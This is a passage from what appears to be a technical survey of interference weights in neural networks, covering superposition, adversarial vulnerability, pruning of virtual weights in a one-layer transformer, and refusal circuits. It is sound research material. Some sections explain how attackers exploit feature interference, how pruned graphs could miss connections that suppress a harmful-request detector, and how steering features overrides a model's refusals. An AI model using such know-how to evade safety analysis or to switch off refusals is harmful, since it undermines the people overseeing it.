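On the joint test, Matryoshka Attribution with the Adam optimizer did best. It ranked the interference weights by how helpful they were, so removing the lowest-ranked ones gave a lower loss than the full network. The other methods had difficulty ordering those weights.

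The joint test favours Matryoshka Attribution, which learns its ranking by minimizing the loss of partly ablated networks. Still, the result shows that finding the intended connections is a different task from finding the set with the lowest loss. If the lowest-loss set contains one of two interference weights that cancel each other, it may have to include the other, though neither is part of the intended circuit.

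Learning a score for each of 16,384 weights is also much easier than learning one for each of trillions. The rebuilt model's one difference from the original is that Arora and colleagues froze W_down, because this reproduced the original behaviour most reliably. The small network could therefore learn to read the features but could not rearrange them so that their overlaps became useful.

### When overlap reinforces the signal

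In both toy models, the input features are independent of one another. Real features are often correlated, which can make interference useful. This happened in the network that Prieto and colleagues trained to reconstruct lists of words from Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and wᵢ is its direction, the reconstruction of word i before the ReLU is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ, where the sum runs over all the other words j.

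The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference. When words are rare and unrelated, the interference is mostly noise, which a negative bias and the ReLU can remove. But if words tend to occur together, the interference is often large when word i is present, so it adds to the signal.

For example, the network reconstructs "Beatles" fairly well in real passages, explaining more than half of its variance, but almost completely fails when "Beatles" is the only word in the list. In real passages, related words supply most of what is missing when the word appears alone. Interference improves the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles". When the related words appear without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading.

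This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths add up to 10,000 if each of the 10,000 words has a direction of length 1, but to only 800 if the words are projected onto the 800 most important dimensions of the data. Prieto and colleagues accordingly find more constructive interference in very narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

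Far more words depended on the other mechanism, in which the ReLU filters out interference. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. Both counts use a threshold of 0.5 for reconstruction quality. The two mechanisms can work together on a single word, as with "Beatles".

The ideal circuit here connects each word only to itself, so the first definition treats every connection between different words as interference. Discarding those connections would remove most of what lets the network reconstruct "Beatles". The second definition would keep the ones that lower the loss, so it is better for describing how a model behaves on ordinary text.

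Even a connection that helps on average can cause mistakes in unusual text. A feature for fraud might receive much of its input from features for topics that usually accompany fraud, such as shell companies. The same connections could activate the feature on a harmless article about company law, and a safety analysis that dropped them as interference couldn't explain the false alarm. This example is hypothetical, and Prieto and colleagues' network is far simpler than a language model.

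### Interference and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too slight for people to notice, that makes a network give the wrong answer. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations for them.

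Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* how the attack would work. Interference is usually small because few features are active and their contributions partly cancel, but an attacker can choose changes whose contributions all have the same sign. In the earlier example of 88 active features, giving every chance contribution the same sign would raise the typical total from about 0.3 to about 2.2. An attacker who could activate the 88 most useful of 10 million features could raise the total to about 12. Real attackers control only the input, so they can't choose features this freely.

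Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions of the 100-feature network with different feature densities. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to attack. The main exception was when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which made the network less vulnerable for a time. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, also reduced the number of features per dimension. In the two networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as large without adversarial training.

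Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This fits the hypothesis, but they could not change superposition in the classifier to see whether its robustness changed.

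In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific prediction. Their toy classifier has fewer dimensions than classes, so the directions for different classes overlap. From these overlaps, they calculated the most effective change to the input. A standard attack found very similar changes, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

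Attacks also transferred between networks with similar overlaps. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led the networks to almost the same arrangement, 98% transferred. With as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Shi and colleagues point out that this test changes the network's width relative to the number of classes, so it doesn't compare networks of the same size with and without superposition.

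Stevinson and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers whose last layer they had narrowed. An attack that made one classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between classes predicted. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89, but accuracy was 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrowed layer, apparently because the network then used fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

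They also found that classifiers trained from different random starts had similar overlaps between classes, with correlations of at least 0.80. This complicates Olah and colleagues' method of comparing two trained networks. Agreement between networks may show that a connection reflects the data, but it doesn't show that it is harmless or useful.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They estimated the number of features a network uses from how evenly activation is spread across a sparse autoencoder's features. They argue that if superposition caused vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce this number. It did for complex tasks or small networks, but for simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, the number rose while robustness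 improved.

This weakens the claim that robustness requires fewer features. Interference could still be a cause, because the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis found that robust toy networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their level of superposition.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training removes features that small changes can easily disrupt. Elimadi trained the 100-feature network on data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training removed exactly the weak ones. But the data almost guarantees this result, because the size of the attack depends on the average size of the whole input, which comes mostly from the strong features. When each feature is active 10% of the time, the attack's size is about 0.95, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The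 network could hardly have learned to reconstruct the weak features under that attack.

Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that it is unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally.

### What a safety analysis can discard

Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored when studying alignment, or at least matter much less than the other weights, because they don't reflect anything the model learned to do. That is a good reason to leave them out when asking, for example, whether a model has learned a general strategy for deceiving its users. Olah and colleagues aren't fully convinced, however, and say that whether a whole model can be analysed through its weights may depend on whether interference weights can be ignored.

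Leaving them out is riskier when the question is whether any input could make a model behave dangerously. The loss test, ERA and TWERA would all discard a connection between two features never active together in the data. But as Stevinson and colleagues note, an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data. Thousands of such connections might suppress a feature that detects harmful requests, and a pruned graph would show none of them. Researchers would need to restore those connections or attack the original model directly before claiming that the detector can't be switched off.

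## A one-layer transformer: scoring and removing 331 million connections

Olah and colleagues could check their scores against circuits they had designed. Nobody knows the intended circuits of a trained language model, but if the model is small enough, researchers can measure how its connections affect its predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson did this for a transformer with about 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

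The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss on new text, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, is 3.38 nats. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give 8.32 nats.

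To list the connections, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept its error as a separate, unscored term. They then multiplied out every path between the tokens and positions at the input, the features, and the logits. The resulting virtual weights are identical on every prompt because the model has no normalization. These weights fall into six families. In the names below, QK stands for the part of an attention head that sets where it attends, and OV for the part that sets what it copies.

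| Family | What each weight connects | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to an output token | 20.97 |
| Features→Logits | A feature to an output token | 16.78 |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a feature | 20.97 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position, through one head, to an output token | 83.89 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position, through one head, to a feature | 83.89 |
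| QK | Two tokens or positions to a head's attention score | 104.86 |

The total is about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The Tokens→Logits weights, for example, depend on only about 2.1 million learned numbers, so these weights can't all vary independently.

### The largest weight from "IN"

The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model has learned to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN". Three paths contribute to the prediction, and none scores "E" highest. The direct path from the current token and position scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely", and the MLP path "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score. For example, if each path gave "E" a score of 2, its own top token 3 and the other two top tokens 0, "E" would total 6 and the others 3 each.

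The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" goes to "utions", the ending of words like "solutions". (The direct path as a whole scores " Mrs" higher because it also includes the position's contribution.) In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. If the weight could have been trained independently of the others, the loss would not have favored a large value.

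This example doesn't depend on how well the transcoder works, because the weight runs directly from one vocabulary token to another. That makes it stronger evidence of interference than an odd connection between two learned features, where the features themselves could be wrong.

### Effectiveness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output distribution, and helpfulness measures whether that change lowers the loss.

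Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's output with and without the weight. Suppose a source with activation s has a weight w to the logit of token j, and the model gives j a probability of p. The weight adds sw to the logit. Removing it multiplies the exponential of that logit by e^(−sw), so the sum that normalizes the probabilities changes by a factor of

r = 1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)).

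The KL divergence is then p·sw + log r. When sw is small, log r is approximately −p·sw + ½p(1 − p)(sw)². The terms in p·sw cancel, leaving ½p(1 − p)(sw)². Averaging over all tokens in the data gives

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)].

A weight into a feature can change many logits at once. The general formula is half the average variance of the weight's contributions to the logits, with the variance taken over the model's output probabilities.

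The factor p(1 − p) makes a large difference. Suppose a source is active on 1% of tokens, always with activation 1. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of ½ × 1 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.00105. A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about ½ × 9 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.00000045. The smaller weight scores more than 2,000 times higher, or about 4,400 times higher with the exact KL divergence. A large weight has almost no effect if the other paths have already made its token very unlikely, as with "utions".

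The score takes little compute because the average in the formula doesn't contain w. One pass over the data collects the average for every source and target, and a single multiplication at the end gives the score. For weights into features, an extra step recalculates the feature's activation without the weight, so the score also counts connections that keep a feature off. Turner and colleagues scored all 331 million weights using about 537 million tokens.

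ERA, the coactivation score described earlier, gave results similar to those of the new formula, which the researchers don't consider the important part of the work. The formula's main advantage is that it follows a weight's effect to the output. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, make a related argument about sparse autoencoders. Their measure of effective interference combines how much features overlap with how they are used, so it can distinguish frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones.

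### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed. For a weight to the logit of token j, it is

helpfulness = E[ log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × 1(j is the next token) ].

For a positive weight, the first term is the harm from promoting j, which takes probability away from every other token. The second term is the benefit, which counts only when j is the next token.

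In the example above, removing the weight of 1 would lower the probability of j from 0.3 to about 0.14. The first term is −0.21 whenever the source is active, so the weight is helpful if j comes next more than 21% of the time. The helpfulness per active token is 0.09 if j comes next 30% of the time and −0.06 if it comes next 15% of the time. Effectiveness is the same in both cases because it depends only on the model's probabilities, not on which token actually comes next.

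Comparing the two formulas shows where harmful weights can come from. Subtracting the exact KL divergence from the helpfulness leaves

w × E[ s × (1(j is the next token) − p) ].

The average in this expression is minus the slope of the loss with respect to w. If training could adjust each virtual weight separately until the loss stopped falling, the slope would be zero. Helpfulness would then equal the KL divergence, which is never negative, so no weight to a logit would be harmful on the training data. A harmful weight therefore indicates either that the model could not set it separately or that training stopped too early. Weight sharing is the natural explanation for "utions", but the loss was still falling when training ended, so some of the other harmful weights may be due to unfinished training.

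Calculating helpfulness takes little compute for weights to logits, because the formula needs only the results of an ordinary forward pass. The other three families contain about 210 million weights. Removing one of these first changes a feature or an attention pattern, so finding the new loss requires recalculating the rest of the model.

Even finding out whether a weight helps or hurts on average takes a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. If the model's improvement over uniform guessing were divided equally among the 331 million weights, each would contribute about 0.000000015 nats. Suppose a weight has this average effect, but its effect on individual tokens varies with a standard deviation of 0.001 nats. After a billion independent tokens, the standard error would be about 0.00000003 nats, twice the size of the effect. Turner and colleagues therefore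 measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

### Where size, effectiveness and helpfulness agree

For the weights from "IN" to the logits, sorting by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list than sorting by size. The effectiveness of "utions" is about a thousand times smaller than that of the top weights. "E" moves up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens are also capitalized continuations that could plausibly follow "IN". Sorting by helpfulness puts these top weights in nearly the same order.

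For other features, weight size is a good guide to which connections matter. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights go to the Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. The vocabulary is too small to include most characters whole, so the model predicts them byte by byte. The feature's largest negative weights suppress tokens like " European". The large positive weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list. A rule that penalized large weights would discard some of this feature's most important connections.

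In a third case, a feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. Most of the weights at the top are then helpful, but harmful ones are still mixed in among the more effective connections. This can happen because effectiveness has no sign. If a token is plausible after a French word but the model already gives it too much probability, a weight that promotes it further is both effective and harmful.

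To see how common these patterns are, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from the six families, taking extra from both ends of the effectiveness ranking, and measured each one's helpfulness over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had a helpfulness close to zero, as expected. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking the weights by size instead gave a smaller gap in some families and none in others.

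The French feature's most effective weights probably fall in the middle of the range for the whole model. If so, the feature doesn't contradict this result. The sample could also have missed a few harmful weights near the top. For someone studying a single feature, though, the mixed range may contain most of the connections of interest, and a high score in that range is only weak evidence that a connection is functional.

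### Removing the least effective weights

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Density | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.0107 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.0702 |

A rise of 0.0107 nats means the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct token falls by about 1%, and a rise of 0.0702 nats means it falls by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results at every density.

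Removing the first 149 million weights barely raises the loss. After that, the increase in loss per weight removed grows quickly. Going from 30% to 15% density removes fewer weights than going from 55% to 30%, yet it raises the loss more than five times as much. At 1% density, the pruned model has about as many weights as the original transformer has parameters, but it performs far worse.

A graph with 50 million connections is still far too large to read, and pruning doesn't necessarily make the remaining connections easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found this in an image model with 70% or 90% of its ordinary weights removed. The circuits for individual image classes had about a third or a ninth as many weights, respectively, but did not take up a smaller share of the remaining weights.

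Turner and colleagues also asked whether a better score could allow more pruning. They measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, again over a billion tokens. Mean helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of the weights, exactly zero for about 13%, and negative for the rest. If this share holds for the whole model, about 158 million weights are helpful, which is more than 50 times the number of parameters. Counting only weights whose helpfulness is clearly distinguishable from zero still leaves tens of percent of the sample.

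However, most of these weights contribute very little. The most helpful 2.43% (about 8 million weights) account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. The negative values in the sample are nearly as numerous as the positive ones but add up to only about a thirteenth as much. The 2.43% estimate is rough because it corresponds to only about 190 weights in the sample, so a few very helpful weights more or fewer could change it noticeably.

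The number of connections to keep therefore depends on how much loss is acceptable. Keeping every weight with a positive mean means keeping nearly half of them. Keeping 99% of the positive helpfulness requires 13.6% of the weights, which is close to the density at which pruning by effectiveness raises the loss by 0.07 nats. Keeping 90% requires 2.43%, but the discarded 10% of helpfulness could include whole behaviours that matter only in rare contexts, like completing the name of a neurotransmitter in capitals.

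### Why there is no natural threshold

The effectiveness scores for the weights from "IN" cover about ten orders of magnitude and are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a single bell-shaped curve. If functional connections and interference were two distinct kinds of weight, the scores might instead form two separate groups, with an obvious place for a threshold in the gap between them.

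This may be because effectiveness is the product of four quantities that each vary widely: the squared weight, the squared activation of the source, how often the source is active, and how plausible the target is. Such products tend to form a continuous spread. A functional connection used in one document in a million can score the same as a useless connection between two common tokens.

The distribution of helpfulness has no gap either. It is centred near zero and roughly symmetrical, with somewhat more values above zero than below. Zero is a meaningful boundary in principle, but many weights have helpfulness so close to zero that its sign is uncertain or makes no practical difference.

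### Removing many weights at once

Both scores have the same weakness as other single ablations, because the effect of removing many weights together isn't the sum of their separate effects. This is partly because effectiveness depends on the square of the change in the logit. Suppose ten weights each add 0.1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3. Removing one has an effect of ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.00105, so the ten separate effects sum to about 0.01. Removing all ten lowers the logit by 1, and the same formula gives 0.105, ten times the sum.

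The scores can also miss weights that matter together but have little effect individually. Suppose ten weights each add 1 to the logit of a token, and together with the rest of the model they give it a probability of 0.999. The factor p(1 − p) is then about 0.001, so each weight scores only 0.0005. Removing any one of them would barely matter, because the token would remain almost certain. Removing all ten would lower its probability to about 0.04 and produce a KL divergence of about 3.1, more than 600 times the sum of the ten scores.

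The pruning results allow a rough check on how much this matters. The effectiveness thresholds that Turner and colleagues report at the three densities imply that the scores of all the weights missing at 15% density add up to at most about 0.052 nats, but the loss rose by 0.070. The comparison isn't exact, because effectiveness measures the change in the output, not the loss, but it suggests that removing the weights together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

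Turner and colleagues used only scores they had designed by hand. They suspect that no other score would do much better, but they did not test a learned ranking like the one Arora and colleagues trained on the toy model. Learning one would be much harder here, with about 20,000 times as many weights as in the toy model.

Removing one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original transformer, because the matrix of Tokens→Logits weights is the product of two narrow matrices, and setting some of its entries to zero generally produces a matrix that can't be factored that way. The pruned model is therefore a description of what the transformer computes rather than a smaller transformer.

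### The same model in another basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the basis, the set of units they draw connections between. The same computation can need many connections in one basis and few in another. They suggest that grouping tokens, for instance by language or part of speech, might simplify the model.

Suppose 100 tokens end words, 100 tokens begin words, and each word-ending token makes every word-beginning token more likely by the same amount. Connecting the tokens directly takes 10,000 weights, and all of them are helpful, so no pruning rule can remove them safely. Adding one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces the same computation to 200 connections, 100 into the unit and 100 out of it.

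A better basis has to keep the units understandable as well as make the connections sparse. The Tokens→Logits weight matrix passes through 256 dimensions, so singular value decomposition can rewrite it as at most 256 separate connections. But each connection would join a mixture of thousands of input tokens to a mixture of thousands of output tokens, and there is no reason to expect that people could say what these mixtures mean.

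Replacing the transcoder could solve only part of the problem in this model, because three of the six families, containing 63% of the virtual weights, don't involve features. Their density comes from using individual tokens, positions and whole attention heads as the units. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their transcoder features respond to more than one thing, and that the attention heads probably do too.

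### Neurons instead of transcoder features

Neurons may be a better basis for MLP layers than people usually assume. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that both point in nearly the same direction as the neuron's. These features were a minority in each transcoder but typically accounted for about half of the activations in later layers, and for more in some models.

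They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With a million features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those were neuron features. If most features change from one training run to the next, so do the virtual weights between them, and a count of the functional weights partly describes the transcoder instead of the model.

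Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the neurons by keeping only the most active ones on each token. With a trained linear correction to the output, this method matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns apparently improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

The case for neurons is weaker in early layers, where neuron features are less common. Neurons also seem to have a clear meaning mostly when strongly active, and they do badly on very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most strongly active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. A graph of neurons might have more stable connections but still need many neurons to represent one specific idea.

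### Splitting up the weights themselves

Another approach is to divide the model's own weight matrices into simpler parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides them into subcomponents, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes along another. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token. Training accounts for joint removal by requiring the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is fully or partly removed, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

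Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the data, and about 205 on an average token. Giving the method up to eight times as much capacity did not increase the number of subcomponents it used, whereas larger transcoders used more features. This is an advantage when counting connections, because splitting one feature into ten also multiplies its connections.

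A test on the decomposition also showed that a small graph can predict the right word and still be incomplete. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A graph of only six subcomponents raises this to 0.895, but partly restoring the other subcomponents in the most damaging combination found lowers it to below 0.0005. Pruning that took such combinations into account kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst-case probability was then 0.443. Many of the extra subcomponents presumably suppress other predictions, so a graph that only has to produce "her" can leave those subcomponents out.

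The effect of removing several subcomponents together is sometimes close to the sum of their individual effects. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowers it to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Adding the two individual effects on the log-odds scale would give 0.048. Single removals can therefore predict the joint effect of two strong subcomponents well when their effects are separate, even though they fail for large numbers of weaker ones.

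This basis doesn't get rid of interference. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a search for the most damaging combination can exploit interference between unused parts of the model, so requiring complete robustness could rule out a correct decomposition. Their decomposition is far from completely robust, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

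It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested the method on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B by asking a language model to pick which of five texts did not belong to a given subcomponent. The judge was right 20% of the time, no better than chance. With their own method, which ties each part of the weights to a feature in the residual stream, it was right 62% of the time. Differences in tuning may explain some of the gap, since they were comparing the older method with their own.

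Choosing connections in a new basis still requires a rule. Cao and colleagues score the connection between two parts with a formula of the same form as ERA, so their score has the same weaknesses.

Turner and colleagues suggest using effectiveness and helpfulness to compare bases as well as to prune connections within one. In a better basis, the vast majority of connections would be ineffective or harmful, and the helpful ones would be few enough to study. This test would usefully supplement tests of whether the units make sense to people. Shi and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests of that kind.

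## Known and unknown names: connections that keep a feature off

Some connections matter because they keep a feature inactive. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that make the model decline to answer. These connections help determine whether the model answers a question or says it doesn't know, but most pruning criteria would drop them.

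### The known-entity circuit

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name, in one word, the sport that Michael Jordan plays, and did the same for Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model. For Jordan, the output is "Basketball". For Batkin, the output is an apology and a statement that the model can't find a record of such a sports figure.

Without the chat format, the model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Pretraining rewards such guesses because the name of a sport usually follows text like this. Later training teaches the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant, so the researchers looked for a mechanism that prevents the guess.

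In the graph for the first word of the apology, sports features promote the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on almost any prompt in the chat format, so they seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names increase their activation further.

On the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are inactive or only weakly active. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress them. To test this account, the researchers changed the activations of whole groups of features:

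| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | The model still doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate "known answer" features | The model invents an answer instead of declining |
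| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | The model eventually declines |

In the last case, the unaltered model names a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features are weakly active, apparently because the model recognizes his name. They suppress the refusal even though the model can't name one of his papers. A graph of the features that promote the title might explain why the model chose that paper, but not why it answered instead of refusing.

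### How strong the evidence is

The third intervention in the table failed, and the others generally needed activations much higher than those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Evidence from another model shows why strong interventions are hard to interpret. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) identified sparse autoencoder features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested two of these features in the chat version of the model. Pushing the activations far along the "unknown entity" direction raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high value within its natural range changed the share by only 1.5 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero.

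Che and Li also exchanged feature values between the questions in each of 148 matched pairs. The model declined to answer 27.7 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Giving the "known entity" feature its known-entity value on the questions about unknown entities removed about a fifth of this gap. The reverse exchange reproduced about a twentieth of it, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. A direction calculated from the average difference between known and unknown entities removed 61% of the gap. This suggests that the model uses information at that point, but that a single feature carries little of it.

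These results weaken the support that strong interventions give to the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They don't refute the account, which involves groups of features in a different model.

Refusal by default may not be common to all models either. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite order in ten open models. Components that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour declining act later, often too weakly to change the outcome. However, the paper's questions were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a missing document, and it measured whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of features.

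### Why common criteria lose the connection

If the "can't answer" features are completely suppressed on the Jordan prompt, they are inactive, so the default attribution graph omits them and every edge into them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they already suspect it matters. But pruning by influence would remove it again. An inactive feature contributes nothing to later nodes, so its influence and the score of every edge into it are zero.

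Looking at many prompts doesn't solve the problem if the filter uses coactivation, as ERA and TWERA do. Although a suppressor that fails on one token in ten can still get a score, one that always keeps its target off gets none. A large negative weight between two features that are never active together may be interference, or it may be what prevents them from being active together.

A cutoff on weight size might preserve a connection that keeps a feature off, since complete suppression often takes a large weight. But it would also preserve large negative interference weights.

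Linear attribution fails because a function called JumpReLU applies a threshold to the feature's input. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the feature receives +3 from one source and −5 from another. Its total input is −2, so it stays off. Small changes in that input would not turn it on, so a linear method gives the −5 a score of zero. Yet without the −5, the feature would have an activation of 3.

### Scoring a connection by what happens without it

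*A counterfactual score* recalculates the feature's activation with the connection removed. Let f_pre be the feature's total input, f its activation, s the activation of the source and w the weight between them. The connection's effect on the feature is

Δf = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − sw).

In the example, f is 0, f_pre is −2 and sw is −5, so

Δf = 0 − JumpReLU(−2 + 5) = −3.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this formula for weights into features. To estimate the effect on the output, it puts Δf into the effectiveness score:

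effectiveness = ½ E[Δf² × Var(v)],

where v lists how much one unit of the feature's activation adds to each logit, with the variance taken as before. On a token like the one in the example, Δf² is 9, whereas the linear method would give zero.

The formula also corrects the linear score for connections that excite a feature. If a feature with a threshold of 1 receives +3 from one source and −1.8 from the rest, its activation is 1.2. The linear score for the first source is 3, but removing it lowers the activation by only 1.2. Near the threshold, the linear score can instead be too low. If the same total of 1.2 includes a contribution of 0.4, removing that contribution turns the feature off, so its effect is 1.2 instead of 0.4.

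Averaging gradients, as Marks and colleagues do, only partly solves the problem. As the −5 shrinks to zero, the total input rises from −2 to 3. The activation stays at zero until the input reaches 1, then jumps to 1 and climbs to 3. The averaged gradient includes the climb but not the jump, so the score is −2 instead of −3. *EAP-GP* (2025) addresses a related problem in gradient-based circuit finding by choosing a path that avoids regions where the gradient is almost zero, but the averaged gradient would still omit the jump on a different path.

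Usefully, suppression affects the counterfactual score only where something else would have activated the feature. If the −5 reaches a feature with no other input, removing the −5 leaves a total of 0, which is still below the threshold, so Δf is zero. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) looks for conflicts between excitation and inhibition in vision models, using images that do both to the same feature at once.

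### The newline feature

For one feature in the one-layer transformer, the researchers could measure the effect of suppressing weights on the loss. The feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, with much weaker activity on some other whitespace tokens. Its 50 strongest activations all occur in repeated declarations in code, and it predicts newlines and other whitespace.

The feature's largest positive weights on the direct path come from token positions, but the position input that arrives through attention almost exactly cancels the direct position input. The remainder is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the input required to activate the feature. The weight from the newline token itself is positive but small, and the strongest negative weights come from whitespace tokens.

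Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness gives a better explanation. The top weights are then the one from the newline token and the negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to earlier code tokens such as "public" and collect similar amounts of input from them. Because of the negative weights, the feature needs more attention input to activate on the other whitespace tokens. For example, suppose attention supplies 4 in both cases and the threshold is 3. If a newline adds 0.2 and a space subtracts 2, the totals are 4.2 and 2, so the feature is active only on the newline.

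Attention therefore provides most of the excitation, but the negative weights help determine which tokens activate the feature. A graph drawn at a newline would show the attention input and omit the whitespace weights, because the current token there is not whitespace. The evidence that these weights are functional is stronger than the evidence for the connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because removing them at their normal strength raises the loss.

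### Finding suppressed features in larger models

Ameisen and colleagues expect contrastive prompts to be important for finding inactive features. They found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names and studying features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar remedy for image classifiers. If a network recognizes an Irish setter partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, attributions on a picture of a setter can't highlight the snout. The researchers therefore also calculate attributions for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where the snout is present and gets a negative score.

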